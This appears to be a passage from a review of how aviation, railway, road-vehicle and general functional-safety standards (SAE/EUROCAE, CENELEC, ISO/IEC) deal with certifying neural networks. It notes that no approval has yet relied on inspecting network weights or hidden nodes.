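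The industry's standards committee at SAE began with *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a gap analysis of why developers cannot rely on current aviation standards to certify AI. This statement of concerns was intended to prepare for ARP6983/ED-324, a standard that would offer an accepted way to comply and that SAE is writing with the European body EUROCAE. The standard's drafters already accept that a trained network breaks the chain of traceability, so they do not expect any applicant to have a complete node trace.

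Researchers working on the collision-avoidance networks at ANITI, the Toulouse AI institute, have also concentrated on methods that do not require anybody to interpret a node. Pagetti (2023) reported that they were working on formal verification and a safety net, even though they have small networks, a precise specification and a strong interest in certification, which are nearly ideal conditions for inspection.

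Railway standards are changing more cautiously. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026) is a draft amendment to the European standard for railway software, with publication planned for April 2027. It adds guidance on AI and machine learning but leaves the standard's core requirements and recommendations unchanged. A developer using a small network would therefore have to meet rules written for conventional programs. A network with exact, documented conditions for every node might meet them more easily than a large one, but the developer would still have to persuade the assessor that this documentation is equivalent to a software design.

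In 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety in general, which offers guidance but sets no requirements. Ladkin (2024) discusses the report in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* and says it is an open question how engineers can verify and validate machine-learning components in safety-critical applications. ISO also published PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles, that year. Manufacturers don't have to follow it unless a regulator or a contract requires it.

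None of these works describes a system whose certification or approval relied on reading weights or hidden nodes. Questar's developers supported it with extensive tests, and doctors used it to aid their own judgement, not to replace it. The F-15 network flew on a research aircraft, where the extracted rules were one of several experimental ways to check it. An applicant who wanted credit for inspection would have no precedent to cite. The applicant and the assessor would need to agree beforehand on what the inspectors must record and how to test whether their account is true.
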